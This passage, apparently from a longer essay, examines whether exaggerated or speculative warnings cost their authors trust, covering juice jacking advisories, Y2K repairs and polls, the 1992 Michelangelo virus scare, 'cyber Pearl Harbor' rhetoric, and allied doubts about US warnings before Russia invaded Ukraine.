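Another objection is that the charger advice is easy to follow. Tom Kirkham, who runs a security company, told Communications of the ACM some months before the letter that phishing was a much more likely danger, but he didn't mind if "a little paranoia" put people off unfamiliar ports. He is surely right about one traveller with a spare adapter. The campaigners would reply that every item on a list of several hundred looks easy to follow when considered alone.

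### Did the warnings cost the agencies trust?

No published study appears to have measured whether travellers believed any of these warnings, whether trust in the FBI, the FCC or the TSA changed afterwards, or whether travellers took the next warning from the same agency less seriously.

There is good evidence that some specialists and journalists lost patience. In 2019 TechSpot's *Los Angeles DA issues juice jacking malware warning* asked whether the officials were "just crying wolf". Boing Boing's *FBI begs Americans to stop plugging their gadgets into USB ports* (2023) compared the FBI's post to police warnings about drugs and razor blades in Halloween sweets. Wysopal said that he "got annoyed" because the FBI had offered no evidence of a problem, and EFF told its readers to ignore the panic. These people follow security news closely, and several question official claims for a living,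 so their irritation is a poor guide to what the general public thinks.

Other reactions suggest that the FBI still had plenty of credibility. Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, told ABC News that the Denver post was probably "informed by an FBI-driven investigation or other intelligence". Thomas Pace, the head of a security company, told CBS News that the bureau has information that even specialists do not. Both men assumed that the FBI had reasons it was not sharing, although the FBI itself said that no specific incident lay behind the post. An agency risks losing this trust, which here took the place of evidence, if people learn that its warnings are sometimes recycled. The loss would matter most when a warning does come from a secret investigation.

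News outlets kept repeating the warnings. In July 2025, two years after fact-checkers had strongly criticised the FBI's post, ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why you shouldn’t use public phone chargers* presented the TSA and FCC warnings as new alerts about something criminals were already doing. USA Today and Forbes revived the TSA's post for the Christmas travel season. The Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, was still giving advice about juice jacking in February 2026, according to The Hacklore Newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine’s Day Edition* (2026). Editors would probably have been more careful if the agencies had lost much credibility with the press, although a frightening travel story attracts readers whether or not the editor believes it.

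The FCC, at least, seems to have reconsidered its warning. By early December 2025 it had taken down its juice jacking page, leaving only a notice that "the content owner" had disabled access. Mackie found that people forgive a false alarm more easily when they understand why it happened, which suggests that the FCC missed a chance by giving no explanation. The FCC does not seem to have reconsidered weak advice more generally, since another of its pages, with a review date of 25 November 2025, tells travellers to test a public Wi-Fi network by deliberately entering the wrong password.

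The demonstrable harm is that the public got worse information. A hospital group repeated cases that nobody could locate, and a consumer site told readers that criminals were using an attack known only from demonstrations. Lower trust in the agencies, less attention to their next warning and neglect of better advice are plausible, but so far only inferred. It is too late to survey people's trust before the 2023 post, but an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show one group the FBI's post and another the same post with the FBI's statement that no incident had prompted it, then ask both how seriously they would take a new FBI warning about something else.

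## Did the Y2K warnings cost their authors trust?

Most Americans sided with the people who warned about the Y2K computer bug in polls taken four days before 1 January 2000 and the day after it, but most sided against them in a 2024 poll. It is hard to say whether the warners deserved this, because the people who repaired the computers and the people who thought most of the repairs were a waste have never agreed on how much danger there was. Nobody seems to have polled travellers about the phone charger warnings.

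### Why the sum came out wrong

In the 1960s and 1970s, when computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. Alan Greenspan wrote such programs long before he chaired the US Federal Reserve. Thomas recounts in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that Greenspan was proud of the space he saved and never imagined the programs would last more than a few years.

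Suppose a bank lent $1,000 in 1999 at 5% simple interest, and its computer calculates the interest a year later.

With four digits: 2000 − 1999 = 1 year, so the interest is $1,000 × 5% × 1 = $50

With two digits: 00 − 99 = −99 years, so the interest is $1,000 × 5% × (−99) = −$4,950

The bank now owes its borrower $4,950. If the program ignores minus signs, the borrower owes the bank that much instead. The same error would give a woman born in 1962 an age of −62 in 2000. According to The New York Review of Books, a negative number could cause further errors or stop the program altogether, depending on how the program was written.

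Unlike rigged chargers, Y2K failures were documented years before 2000. In 1992 a school in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds, because she was born in "88" and 92 − 88 = 4. Companies also tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. When the carmaker Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The undocumented threat was that thousands of systems would fail at once and bring down others that depended on them.

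Nobody could calculate the chance of that, because nobody knew how many machines used the date for anything important. Much of the worry was about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate for these chips was 2–3%, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, thousands of times lower, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that a tenth of them used dates. Of those, 4% had a fault, or about three controllers. Even three mattered, because Kraft would have had to destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked.

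### What the warners had predicted

Y2K warnings differed in how much harm they predicted. Some religious and survivalist groups expected civilisation to collapse, and the economist Edward Yardeni forecast severe economic damage. In February 1999 the Senate committee warned that many organisations critical to Americans' safety were not yet fully engaged with the problem, in a passage that Balkam (1999) circulated to other campaigners. By the end of the year official forecasts were mild, and President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* (1999).

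John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K work, was just as calm about the date itself. But in an interview on 18 January 2000, published as the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said it had been clear to him two years earlier that if nobody did any more work, "the world as we knew it would end". He thought that without that work the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. His warning was about what would happen if people did nothing, and they had done a great deal, so a quiet New Year could not refute it.

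Other warnings were unconditional, and some were plainly false alarms. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around 1 January 2000. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries that had done little to prepare, and partly carried out those plans. No disaster followed in any of these countries. The Senate committee later admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

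### How much the repairs cost

The most familiar figure for worldwide spending, $500 billion, came from a journalist at Newsweek. The Senate committee listed it beside several lower ones.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.3 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation, a research firm |
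| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
| World | about $200 billion | Koskinen |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

Only the first figure is close to an account of money spent. Koskinen explained that he based his figure on the Commerce Department's $100 billion, which he took to be about half of the world's spending. Estimators could use different methods, and one common shortcut was to count lines of code and allow a dollar for each.

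It is also unclear how much of this spending the warnings caused. Many organisations replaced old computers that they would have replaced within two or three years anyway, and a good deal of the money came out of existing technology budgets. But some repairs did damage. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the turn of the year. The Senate committee's list of glitches includes a Milwaukee telephone directory that had so many errors after a Y2K software update that the company agreed to reprint part of it.

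### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) accepted that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems, but argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He had been a public sceptic before 1 January 2000, so his criticism was not just hindsight.

Quiggin's main evidence is that places that prepared little suffered little harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Small businesses and schools in many countries also made few preparations. None of them had serious trouble in January 2000. Official reports attributed this partly to lower dependence on computers, which Quiggin finds plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy. He adds that if old mainframe programs were the problem,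 countries that still relied on them should have suffered most.

Quiggin thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing systems only after they broke, with thorough checks only for systems that could not stop even briefly. He cites the final report of Koskinen's council, which said that more than 70% of companies surveyed before 1 January 2000 had already had Y2K glitches, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. Some people took this as evidence of how widespread the fault was. The council thought it also showed that companies could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing the public, and Quiggin concludes that most small businesses had successfully fixed on failure.

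He also argues that officials could have known this in time. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in the following year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That inference is too quick, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, seeing no failures in 1999 is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and so with five or six in 2000. But even that is far fewer than many people feared, so the 1999 evidence should have calmed them more than it did.

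Quiggin attributes the heavy spending by so many sensible managers to lopsided blame. Managers who argued for waiting would get little thanks for the savings and could be sued if anything broke, while those who checked everything were safe because they could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. He thinks the threat of lawsuits also helps to explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where courts play a larger part in deciding who pays for accidents.

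### What the defenders answer

Engineers found faults that would have mattered. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, says that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire back, and that BP found an error on its oil platforms that, by BP's own account, justified its whole Y2K programme. Koskinen cites a Los Angeles County estimate that about 60% of the county's systems would have stopped. These claims come from people with work to defend, but they are about particular faults, which somebody could in principle have checked.

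On Italy, the defenders argue that countries that started late used other people's work. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. By the end the price had fallen to a few cents, because programmers had written tools that did most of the repairs, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported. Late starters also learned what they could ignore. Engineers had spent about a year testing lifts before they established that lifts were safe, and after that nobody else had to test them. Suppliers sent corrected software to careful and careless customers alike.

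Italy had also spent money on the problem. In figures that Thomas reproduces, spending in 1999 came to about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, with the number of lines serving as a rough guide to how many computers each country had. The gap over the whole period was wider, because American work had started years earlier. If the United States spent $100 billion in total, that is about $580 a line, and Italy's late start suggests that most of its spending fell in 1999. On these very rough numbers, Italy spent about a sixth as much per line as the United States to get through the date change.

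More may also have gone wrong than anyone reported. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. In News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten*, a professor who had advised businesses on Y2K said that a telecommunications company he would not name had 100 errors in the first week of 2000. But errors that a company can hide from its own customers are hardly serious, and they fit Quiggin's argument at least as well.

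A failure in England is harder for him to explain. A Sheffield hospital used computers to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from the women's ages. From 4 January to 24 May 2000 the software got the ages wrong, and about 150 women received incorrect results, most of them over 35 and wrongly told that their risk was low. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* reported that one woman's estimated risk rose from 1 in 1,320 to 1 in 80 when the hospital corrected it. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but assumed that the mix of women being tested had changed.

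Fixing on failure only works if somebody notices the failure. Shop staff notice a dead till at once, but a wrong probability in medical screening is hard to tell from a right one. Quiggin would presumably say that screening systems needed checking beforehand, but his policy then depends on managers knowing which of their systems can fail unnoticed. Thomas describes a meeting of 60 technology directors from one large British group, none of whom was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors.

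### What the comparison with Italy can show

A fair test of the repairs would have required some countries to go without them altogether. Italy was more like an unvaccinated child in a vaccinated school. The child's good health shows that it did not need a vaccination that year, given everyone else's, but is little evidence of what would have happened if the whole school had refused.

The comparison refutes the forecasts that unprepared countries would be in chaos. It is also good evidence that many small organisations could safely have waited. It provides almost no evidence about large banks, because neither side names one that left its old software alone. Koskinen doubts that the big banks could have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. He is probably right, since the US government began coordinated work in 1995 and was still working on it in mid-1999.

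Not every country could have followed Italy's example, because somebody had to build the tools and test the lifts. Quiggin asked whether Australia had to be among them. It spent an estimated A$12 billion, a figure he suspects is too high, and a country of its size might well have let the Americans go first. The defenders' only good answer is that nobody knew in 1997 how cheap the repairs would become.

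Official reviews did not settle the matter. The Senate committee judged that the spending was "indeed necessary" because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real. That reasoning rightly avoids outcome bias. But the committee had issued some of the warnings itself, and in its report it thanked its own members for their contribution to the success. It did not estimate what a smaller effort would have achieved. Quiggin says the Australian government's 17-page report did not attempt to compare costs with benefits. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, also remarked on how little anyone had discussed whether the expense was justified. The most common view they found was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

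The danger was quite possibly both real and exaggerated. Thomas, who calls the repairs a major success, concedes that people overstated the threat, some to sell equipment and others as "a necessary step" to get attention. He also says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock.

### The preparedness paradox

Harris Miller, the head of an American technology trade association, illustrated the preparedness paradox by comparing the critics to people who tell a surgeon that an operation can't have been a big deal because the patient is fine. Koskinen thought it ironic that people doubted the problem because so many others had worked so steadily to solve it.

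The formula for revising a belief when no cases appear shows how the paradox arises. Suppose someone thought, on 31 December 1999, that a large bank's original software had a 50% chance of failing disastrously. The bank has repaired it, which leaves perhaps a 5% chance of a visible disaster even if the danger was real. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50% to 0.475/0.975, or about 49%. For a small firm that repaired nothing, where a real danger would have shown itself 90% of the time, the same quiet New Year lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%.

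The lack of failures at the repaired bank is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the repairs were pointless or that they worked. The lack of failures at the unrepaired firm is informative, but only about similar firms. Much of the public argument over Y2K confused the two cases, with one side talking about banks and the other about corner shops.

People can abuse the paradox, because anyone who issues a warning can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Quiggin pointed out that an uneventful New Year could "always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". Herley makes the same complaint about security advice that no observation can refute. The Y2K danger was easier to verify than most, because a programmer could point to the line of code, set the clock forward and show what happened without waiting for January 2000. If companies had published those tests, with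 an estimate of what each fault would have cost, outsiders could have judged how much harm the repairs prevented. Companies had little reason to publish them, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

A programmer who commented on Quiggin's later essay, *Y2K*, drew a gloomier conclusion, which Quiggin endorsed. If people prepare and nothing happens, the press reports that they wasted money. If something does happen, it will be slightly different from what they prepared for, and the press will report the gaps in their preparation. If they don't prepare, they are told they should have seen it coming if something happens, and called lucky fools if nothing does.

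### The polls of 1999, 2000 and 2024

The press may well behave like that, but the public did not, at least at first. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports the first poll, and CBS News' *Poll* (2000) reports the second, from January 2. YouGov ran the third 24 years later.

| Poll | Sample | Favourable to the warners | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
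| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | 622 US adults, by telephone | The warnings are "necessary precautions": 59% | "Unnecessary overreactions": 38% |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | 707 US adults, by telephone | Few problems because of "time and effort spent fixing them": 63% | "Problems not serious to begin with": 32% |
| YouGov, 11–28 January 2024 | People aged 30 and over, from an online poll of 1,000 US adult citizens | "A serious problem which was effectively managed": 14% | "An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources": 68% |

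In the CBS News poll, taken soon after the date had passed without disaster, most people credited the repairs, as the defenders do. The preparedness paradox had little effect on them, so if opinion turned against the warnings, it did so later.

The Y2K warnings probably did cost their authors trust. Excluding people who gave neither answer, the unfavourable share was 34% in the CBS News poll and 83% in YouGov's. That gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain. One plausible reason is that in 1999 the repairs were in the news and people knew colleagues working on them, whereas people looking back from 2024 mostly remember that nothing happened.

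But the three polls do not show a trend, because they asked different questions. Gallup asked about the warnings before anyone knew the outcome. CBS News asked why there had been so few problems. YouGov offered two answers that each combined more than one claim, and neither fits someone who thinks, like Thomas, that the problem was serious but exaggerated. The word "wasted" may also have attracted people who only thought too much money was spent. The samples also differed. A 30-year-old in YouGov's poll was about five at the start of 2000, and none of its respondents under 42 would have been old enough for the earlier polls of adults. YouGov does not report how many respondents were 30 or over, and it drew them from volunteers, whereas the other two pollsters used random samples.

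Another problem is that some people seem to have quickly forgotten their concerns about Y2K. In late August 1999, 36% of Americans told Gallup (1999) that they were very or somewhat concerned about it, down from 56% the previous December. On 2 January 2000, only 16% told CBS News that they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems in the United States. Some of that drop may be due to the wording and some to a real fall in worry during the autumn, but just five days before the CBS poll, 37% had told Gallup that major problems were likely.

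In a 2024 YouGov poll, 32% of respondents said they had been concerned about Y2K at the time, close to the figure for August 1999. But 72% remembered most other people being concerned, and the 1999 polls show no such majority in the months before the date. Many Americans may be condemning a panic that they remember in others but that few people felt. Those who remembered others being very concerned were also more likely to say people had worried too much.

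Although 68% of YouGov's respondents chose the answer about waste, more approved than disapproved of how the government, Congress, banks and computer companies had handled Y2K. Respondents apparently could think the problem was exaggerated without blaming the people in charge. This is the closest any of the polls comes to measuring a loss of credibility, and it shows no sign of a large one. But the question was about past conduct, and a person can approve of how officials handled one scare and still be slower to believe them about the next.

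### Whether anyone paid for the warnings

Between December 1998 and August 1999, the share of Americans who had heard "a great deal" about Y2K rose from 39% to 64%, and the share confident that the federal government would fix its computers in time rose from 68% to 81%. Months of official talk about a possible disaster evidently did not make people think the officials incompetent, though neither figure measures belief in the warnings.

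Some individuals who gave warnings were mocked or criticized. Peter de Jager, one of the earliest, told Columbia Engineering that people first laughed at him and then, once they saw that the danger was real, called him a "fear monger". By his account, people insulted him while he was giving the warnings, so the insults were not a penalty for a false alarm. Yardeni was criticized after the event, when a column in Communications of the ACM awarded him and other pundits "a resounding raspberry" for predicting disaster without understanding the software. The columnist was even angrier with people who later called the repairs a waste, which suggests that programmers distinguished between the forecasters and the people who had found the faults.

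Officials and managers seem to have lost almost no credibility over the warnings. Quiggin observes that nobody sued over excessive spending and no inquiry assigned blame, so managers had been right to think that overspending was safe. The sceptics gained equally little from being right. Looking back, Quiggin says people like him got "vindication, but no credit".

The remaining possibility is that Y2K damaged the credibility of warnings about other things. Thomas says that people often cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings, such as those about climate change. People also bring it up in arguments about AI. They clearly use the example, but it may not persuade anyone, since a person who already rejects climate science will cite any convenient precedent. No published study appears to have measured whether Y2K made people less likely to believe or act on a later warning, so the claim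 that it did is untested.

Among specialists, the warnings may have had the opposite effect. Some computers count time in seconds with a number that will become too large to store in 2038, a fault similar to Y2K. In 2000 the Senate committee predicted that the sensational coverage of Y2K would make future engineers much less likely to be caught off guard by such dates. The programmer who complained to Quiggin about the press was already modifying small industrial systems so that their clocks would run past 2038.

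## Did warnings of speculative attacks weaken later warnings?

Nobody has measured whether Y2K made people doubt later warnings, but three other episodes come closer to a test because similar warnings followed each one. In 1992 antivirus companies and the press predicted that a computer virus would wipe millions of machines, and they kept warning about viruses for years. From the early 1990s American officials and experts repeatedly warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and in 2021 and 2022 it warned its allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. There is good evidence that people doubted a later warning because of an earlier one only in the case of Ukraine.

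### The Michelangelo virus of March 1992

The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks. If someone started a computer with an infected floppy in the drive, the virus copied itself to the hard disk and from there to other floppies. It did no other harm until 6 March, the artist's birthday, when starting an infected computer made it overwrite parts of the hard disk. Researchers found it in early 1991. Cluley recalls in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* that by early 1992 several firms had shipped it by accident, including Intel, which sent out more than 800 infected disks. The virus was therefore documented, but nobody had recorded it destroying data on anything like the scale forecasters described.

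Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, logged the forecasts day by day.

| Date in 1992 | Forecaster | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | A reporter for the news agency UPI | Hundreds of thousands of computers could lose data |
| 11 February | John McAfee, head of an antivirus company | 5 million computers are infected |
| 21 February | Central Point Software, a competitor of McAfee's | Up to 5 million computers may suffer |
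| 2 March | McAfee, on television | "over a million systems infected now" |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | A quarter of American PCs are thought to be infected |

McAfee said afterwards that he had given reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick", according to Smith in *The Little Virus That Didn't*. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* describes how "as many as five million" became simply five million as it passed from one story to the next. But McAfee's own reports gave little support to the top of his range. In January he had said that about 6,000 sites reported the virus in the previous year, each with between one and 100 infected machines, which makes a total of at most about 600,000.

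On the day, AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Reporters who tried to track the damage found a few thousand affected computers worldwide. That count included 2,400 at a New Jersey college where only 400 machines turned out to have any virus. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, a history written by the antivirus firm Dr Solomon's, gives 5,000 to 10,000, and a student project at Stanford gives about 20,000. McAfee's new figure was 10,000. He assumed that the victims who telephoned him were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. None of these numbers is reliable. Cluley points out that anyone whose computer broke that day would probably have blamed the virus.

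McAfee attributed the low damage partly to the precautions people had taken. This is another example of the preparedness paradox, but here there were data to test the claim, because people who clean a virus off a computer usually know they have found one. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes six years of monitoring several hundred thousand PCs by the team at IBM. In the two weeks before 6 March, reports of viruses rose to unprecedented levels because so many people were looking. They found Stoned, the most common virus of the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Even at that peak, IBM recorded fewer than one Michelangelo incident for every 2,000 PCs. If five million of the world's roughly 100 million PCs had been infected, the figure would have been about 100 machines in every 2,000. One incident could involve several machines, and these companies were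 better protected than most, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap. The precautions saved some people's data, but there was no disaster on the forecast scale for them to avert. IBM's researchers estimated at the time that about as many hard disks would fail on 6 March from ordinary faults as from the virus.

Antivirus companies gained from the scare. Shops sold out of their software, and McAfee's company raised $42 million by selling shares to the public that October. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992) wrote in June that with every such crisis the industry "laughs itself all the way to the bank". McAfee replied that he had never contacted a reporter, and that the scare had cost him money in the short term because most callers had not paid for his software.

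Commercial interest does not explain the forecasts very well, though. The largest came from Brunnstein, an academic whose university gave away its removal tool, and some people who called the scare overblown worked for antivirus companies, including Alan Solomon, Cluley's employer at the time. Another told the Associated Press that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus.

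### What happened to virus warnings after 1992

People in the industry were sure that the scare had damaged their credibility. The Dr Solomon's history says that there were "a lot of discredited experts around" after 6 March, and that the damage to people giving sensible advice outweighed any gain in awareness. Cluley, who worked for the same company, writes that newspapers turned on the firms that had told them about the risk and accused them of exploiting fear, an accusation that never went away. Smith worried in his article that wary journalists might ignore more common viruses in future.

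Rosenberger's log has some evidence for this. The main news agencies stopped reporting on viruses on the morning of 7 March and had filed no story devoted to them by 17 March, when the log ends. They even ignored Friday 13 March, the trigger date of another virus that they had hyped in 1989. But ten days is a short time, and other outlets published new warnings during it. USA Today listed more viruses due to strike that month on 9 March, and a week later Newsweek told readers to "beware the next round".

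*Computer Virus Update* (1995), in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that most of the fear had gone by March 1995, when the date fell on a weekday for the first time in three years. It also reports that businesses had kept installing antivirus software, so they had less to fear, and the decline may not be a cry-wolf effect. A manager at an antivirus company said that people working from home showed little interest in the subject, but he gave no figure for their interest before 1992, so it is impossible to tell whether the scare had reduced it.

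The scare is also evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect. On 17 February 1992 a Washington Post reporter reminded readers that past virus scares had often proved overblown, but two weeks later the five million figure was on national television. The false alarm of 1989 had evidently not made editors or the people queuing for software much harder to convince.

### Two decades of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

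Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told Congress in 1991 that poorly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". The UPI story of 29 January 1992 about the Michelangelo virus quoted him suggesting, wrongly, that the virus could infect a computer that merely read a data disk. Officials and commentators used versions of the Pearl Harbor phrase for the next two decades. The best-known use was by Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, in October 2012. He told business executives in New York that attackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid, and that the result could be "a cyber Pearl Harbor" with physical destruction and loss of life.

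Panetta's warning had a partial precedent. Two years earlier, researchers had discovered Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But no documented cyberattack had killed large numbers of people.

Critics call this threat inflation, which means making a danger look larger or more certain than the evidence justifies. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2012) compare the warnings with the claims about Iraq before 2003 and with the "bomber gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers than the United States did. They ask for a better justification before the government spends more on the problem. Brito summarized the argument in Technology Liberation Front's *Threat Inflation in Cybersecurity Policy* (2011), writing that there was very little verifiable evidence and that a "cyber-industrial complex"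 might be creating demand for its own products as well as meeting it.

The communication scholar Sean Lawson is more concerned that the warnings prepare people for the wrong thing. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* uses research on past disasters and wars to argue that the scenarios are unrealistic and reflect an old fear of technology running out of control. In 2016 Russian hackers interfered in the US presidential election by stealing and leaking emails, which is very different from attacking a power station. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of the phrase's use from 1991 to 2016, notes that many people have since judged the comparison inaccurate. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson goes further and says that such analogies may harm the country's ability to deal with the threats it actually faces.

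Others thought the critics were too dismissive. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* welcomed the debate that Brito and Watkins had started but judged their conclusions incorrect. Later attacks strengthened that side's case. In December 2015 attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. In 2021 a criminal ransomware attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States to shut it down for several days.

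Panetta was right that hackers would go after power and fuel supplies, but the attacks so far have been on a smaller scale than he warned of. Engineers in Ukraine restored the power by hand within hours, and the pipeline's operator shut it down as a precaution after the criminals had attacked the company's business computers. Whether his warning has come true depends on whether any serious attack on infrastructure counts or only one that causes mass casualties. Even by the stricter standard, it can't be called a false alarm, because Panetta gave no date.

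Commentators have made it harder to judge whether the warnings came true by applying the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" to much milder events, including the theft of personnel records from the US government and the SolarWinds hack, in which spies got into official networks through a software update. A paper from the Cato Institute objects that neither resembles the death and destruction the phrase implies, and that everyone would notice a real cyber Pearl Harbor. People disagree in the same way about which events would confirm warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

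It is hard to find anyone who believed a later cyber warning less because of these earlier ones. A month after Panetta spoke, the US Senate blocked the cybersecurity bill he was promoting, but it had already blocked the bill in August, and opponents objected mainly to regulating private companies. Critics like Brito and Watkins doubted the warnings because they lacked evidence, and would presumably have doubted the first one for the same reason. Speakers also kept using the phrase, which suggests they expected it to work. Lawson complained that people prepared for the wrong attack. That harm is in some ways the opposite of lost credibility, because it requires people to have believed the warnings.

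### From Iraq's weapons to the invasion of Ukraine

The claims about Iraq were an unusual kind of warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that President Bush consistently gave the threat from Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as the reason for going to war, from his first detailed case in October 2002 to his ultimatum in March 2003. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but the claim that it still had them was undocumented. After the invasion, inspectors could search the country, and they found little more than some old chemical shells. As with the dig at Et-Tell, finding so little was strong evidence that what they were looking for wasn't there.

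Eighteen years later the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. According to a Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), only Britain and the Baltic states were fully convinced, and people in Paris and Berlin remembered the emphatic American claims about Iraq. The account says this "deeply flawed analysis" affected every discussion in the months before Russia attacked. The Post interviewed more than three dozen senior American, Ukrainian, European and NATO officials, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). The passage about Iraq paraphrases them without naming them, and officials who wrongly doubted the warning may prefer an explanation that blames someone else. Even so, it is much better evidence of lost credibility than anything about chargers, Y2K or Michelangelo, because it comes from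 people who had to decide whether to believe a later warning.

They had other reasons for doubt. Some told the Post that Washington had badly overestimated the Afghan government, which collapsed in August 2021. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. President Zelensky also doubted that an invasion made sense for Russia, and worried that talk of war would damage Ukraine's economy. The Americans and British had also been wrong about the timing. Officials had thought an attack on 20 January likely, and President Biden had told allies that one could come on 16 February. The invasion began on 24 February, while the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv for talks.

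A calculation shows how these doubts could combine. Suppose the Americans would issue a warning 90% of the time if Russia was going to invade, and 10% of the time if it was bluffing. An analyst who remembers Iraq might raise the second figure to 30%. Bayes' rule gives the following chances of an invasion after a warning.

| Analyst's estimate before the warning | After it, trusting the Americans | After it, with Iraq in mind |
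|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 10%, because a war would be so costly for Russia | 50% | 25% |

In these invented figures, remembering Iraq has a real effect on whether officials doubt the warning, but thinking the war irrational has a larger one. An official could therefore honestly say that Iraq had made them doubt the warning, even if they would have doubted it anyway.

The pattern of belief among allies also fits poorly with a cry-wolf effect. Britain, which had joined the invasion of Iraq and published its own mistaken claims about the weapons, believed the United States in 2022. So did the Baltic governments, which had supported the war. France and Germany had opposed it and were sceptical again in 2022. Britain collected much of its own intelligence on Russia, and the Baltic states have good reason to fear their neighbour. For France and Germany, Iraq may have confirmed an older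 wariness of American claims more than it created a new one.

### How the United States tried to win belief

American officials knew they had this problem. According to HuffPost, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a reporter who raised Iraq that the earlier intelligence had concerned a "hidden thing", whereas more than 100,000 Russian troops were now in plain view. Anyone could confirm the buildup from commercial satellite pictures and social media videos, but the allies disagreed about Russia's intentions, which the images could not show.

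The two governments also released intelligence early and in unusual quantities. According to NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, they did so mainly to convince allies of the threat and secondarily to deter Russia. Parakilas (2022) contrasts these "remarkably specific" disclosures with the 2003 speech in which Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Antony Blinken, a later secretary of state, spoke to the same council on 17 February 2022. He acknowledged that earlier intelligence had proved wrong, said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", and promised to accept any criticism if Russia did not invade.

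Blinken handled the risk of a false alarm sensibly by saying in advance how he would respond to one. Even so, French military intelligence accepted the warning only on the evening before the attack, after seeing material from allies. The releases may still have helped governments respond quickly once the invasion began, which NDU Press lists as one of their purposes, but nobody can say how much slower the response would have been without them.

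Being right about Ukraine does not seem to have made the American public trust the agencies much. A poll that Sentinel Colorado reported about a year after the invasion found that only 18% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in them. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the poll cannot show whether Iraq had lowered trust or Ukraine had raised it.

### Interest, precision and admitting a mistake

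| | Michelangelo | Cyber Pearl Harbor | Iraq's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's interest | Many forecasters sold the remedy | Officials wanted laws and money, and contractors wanted business | The US government wanted support for a war |
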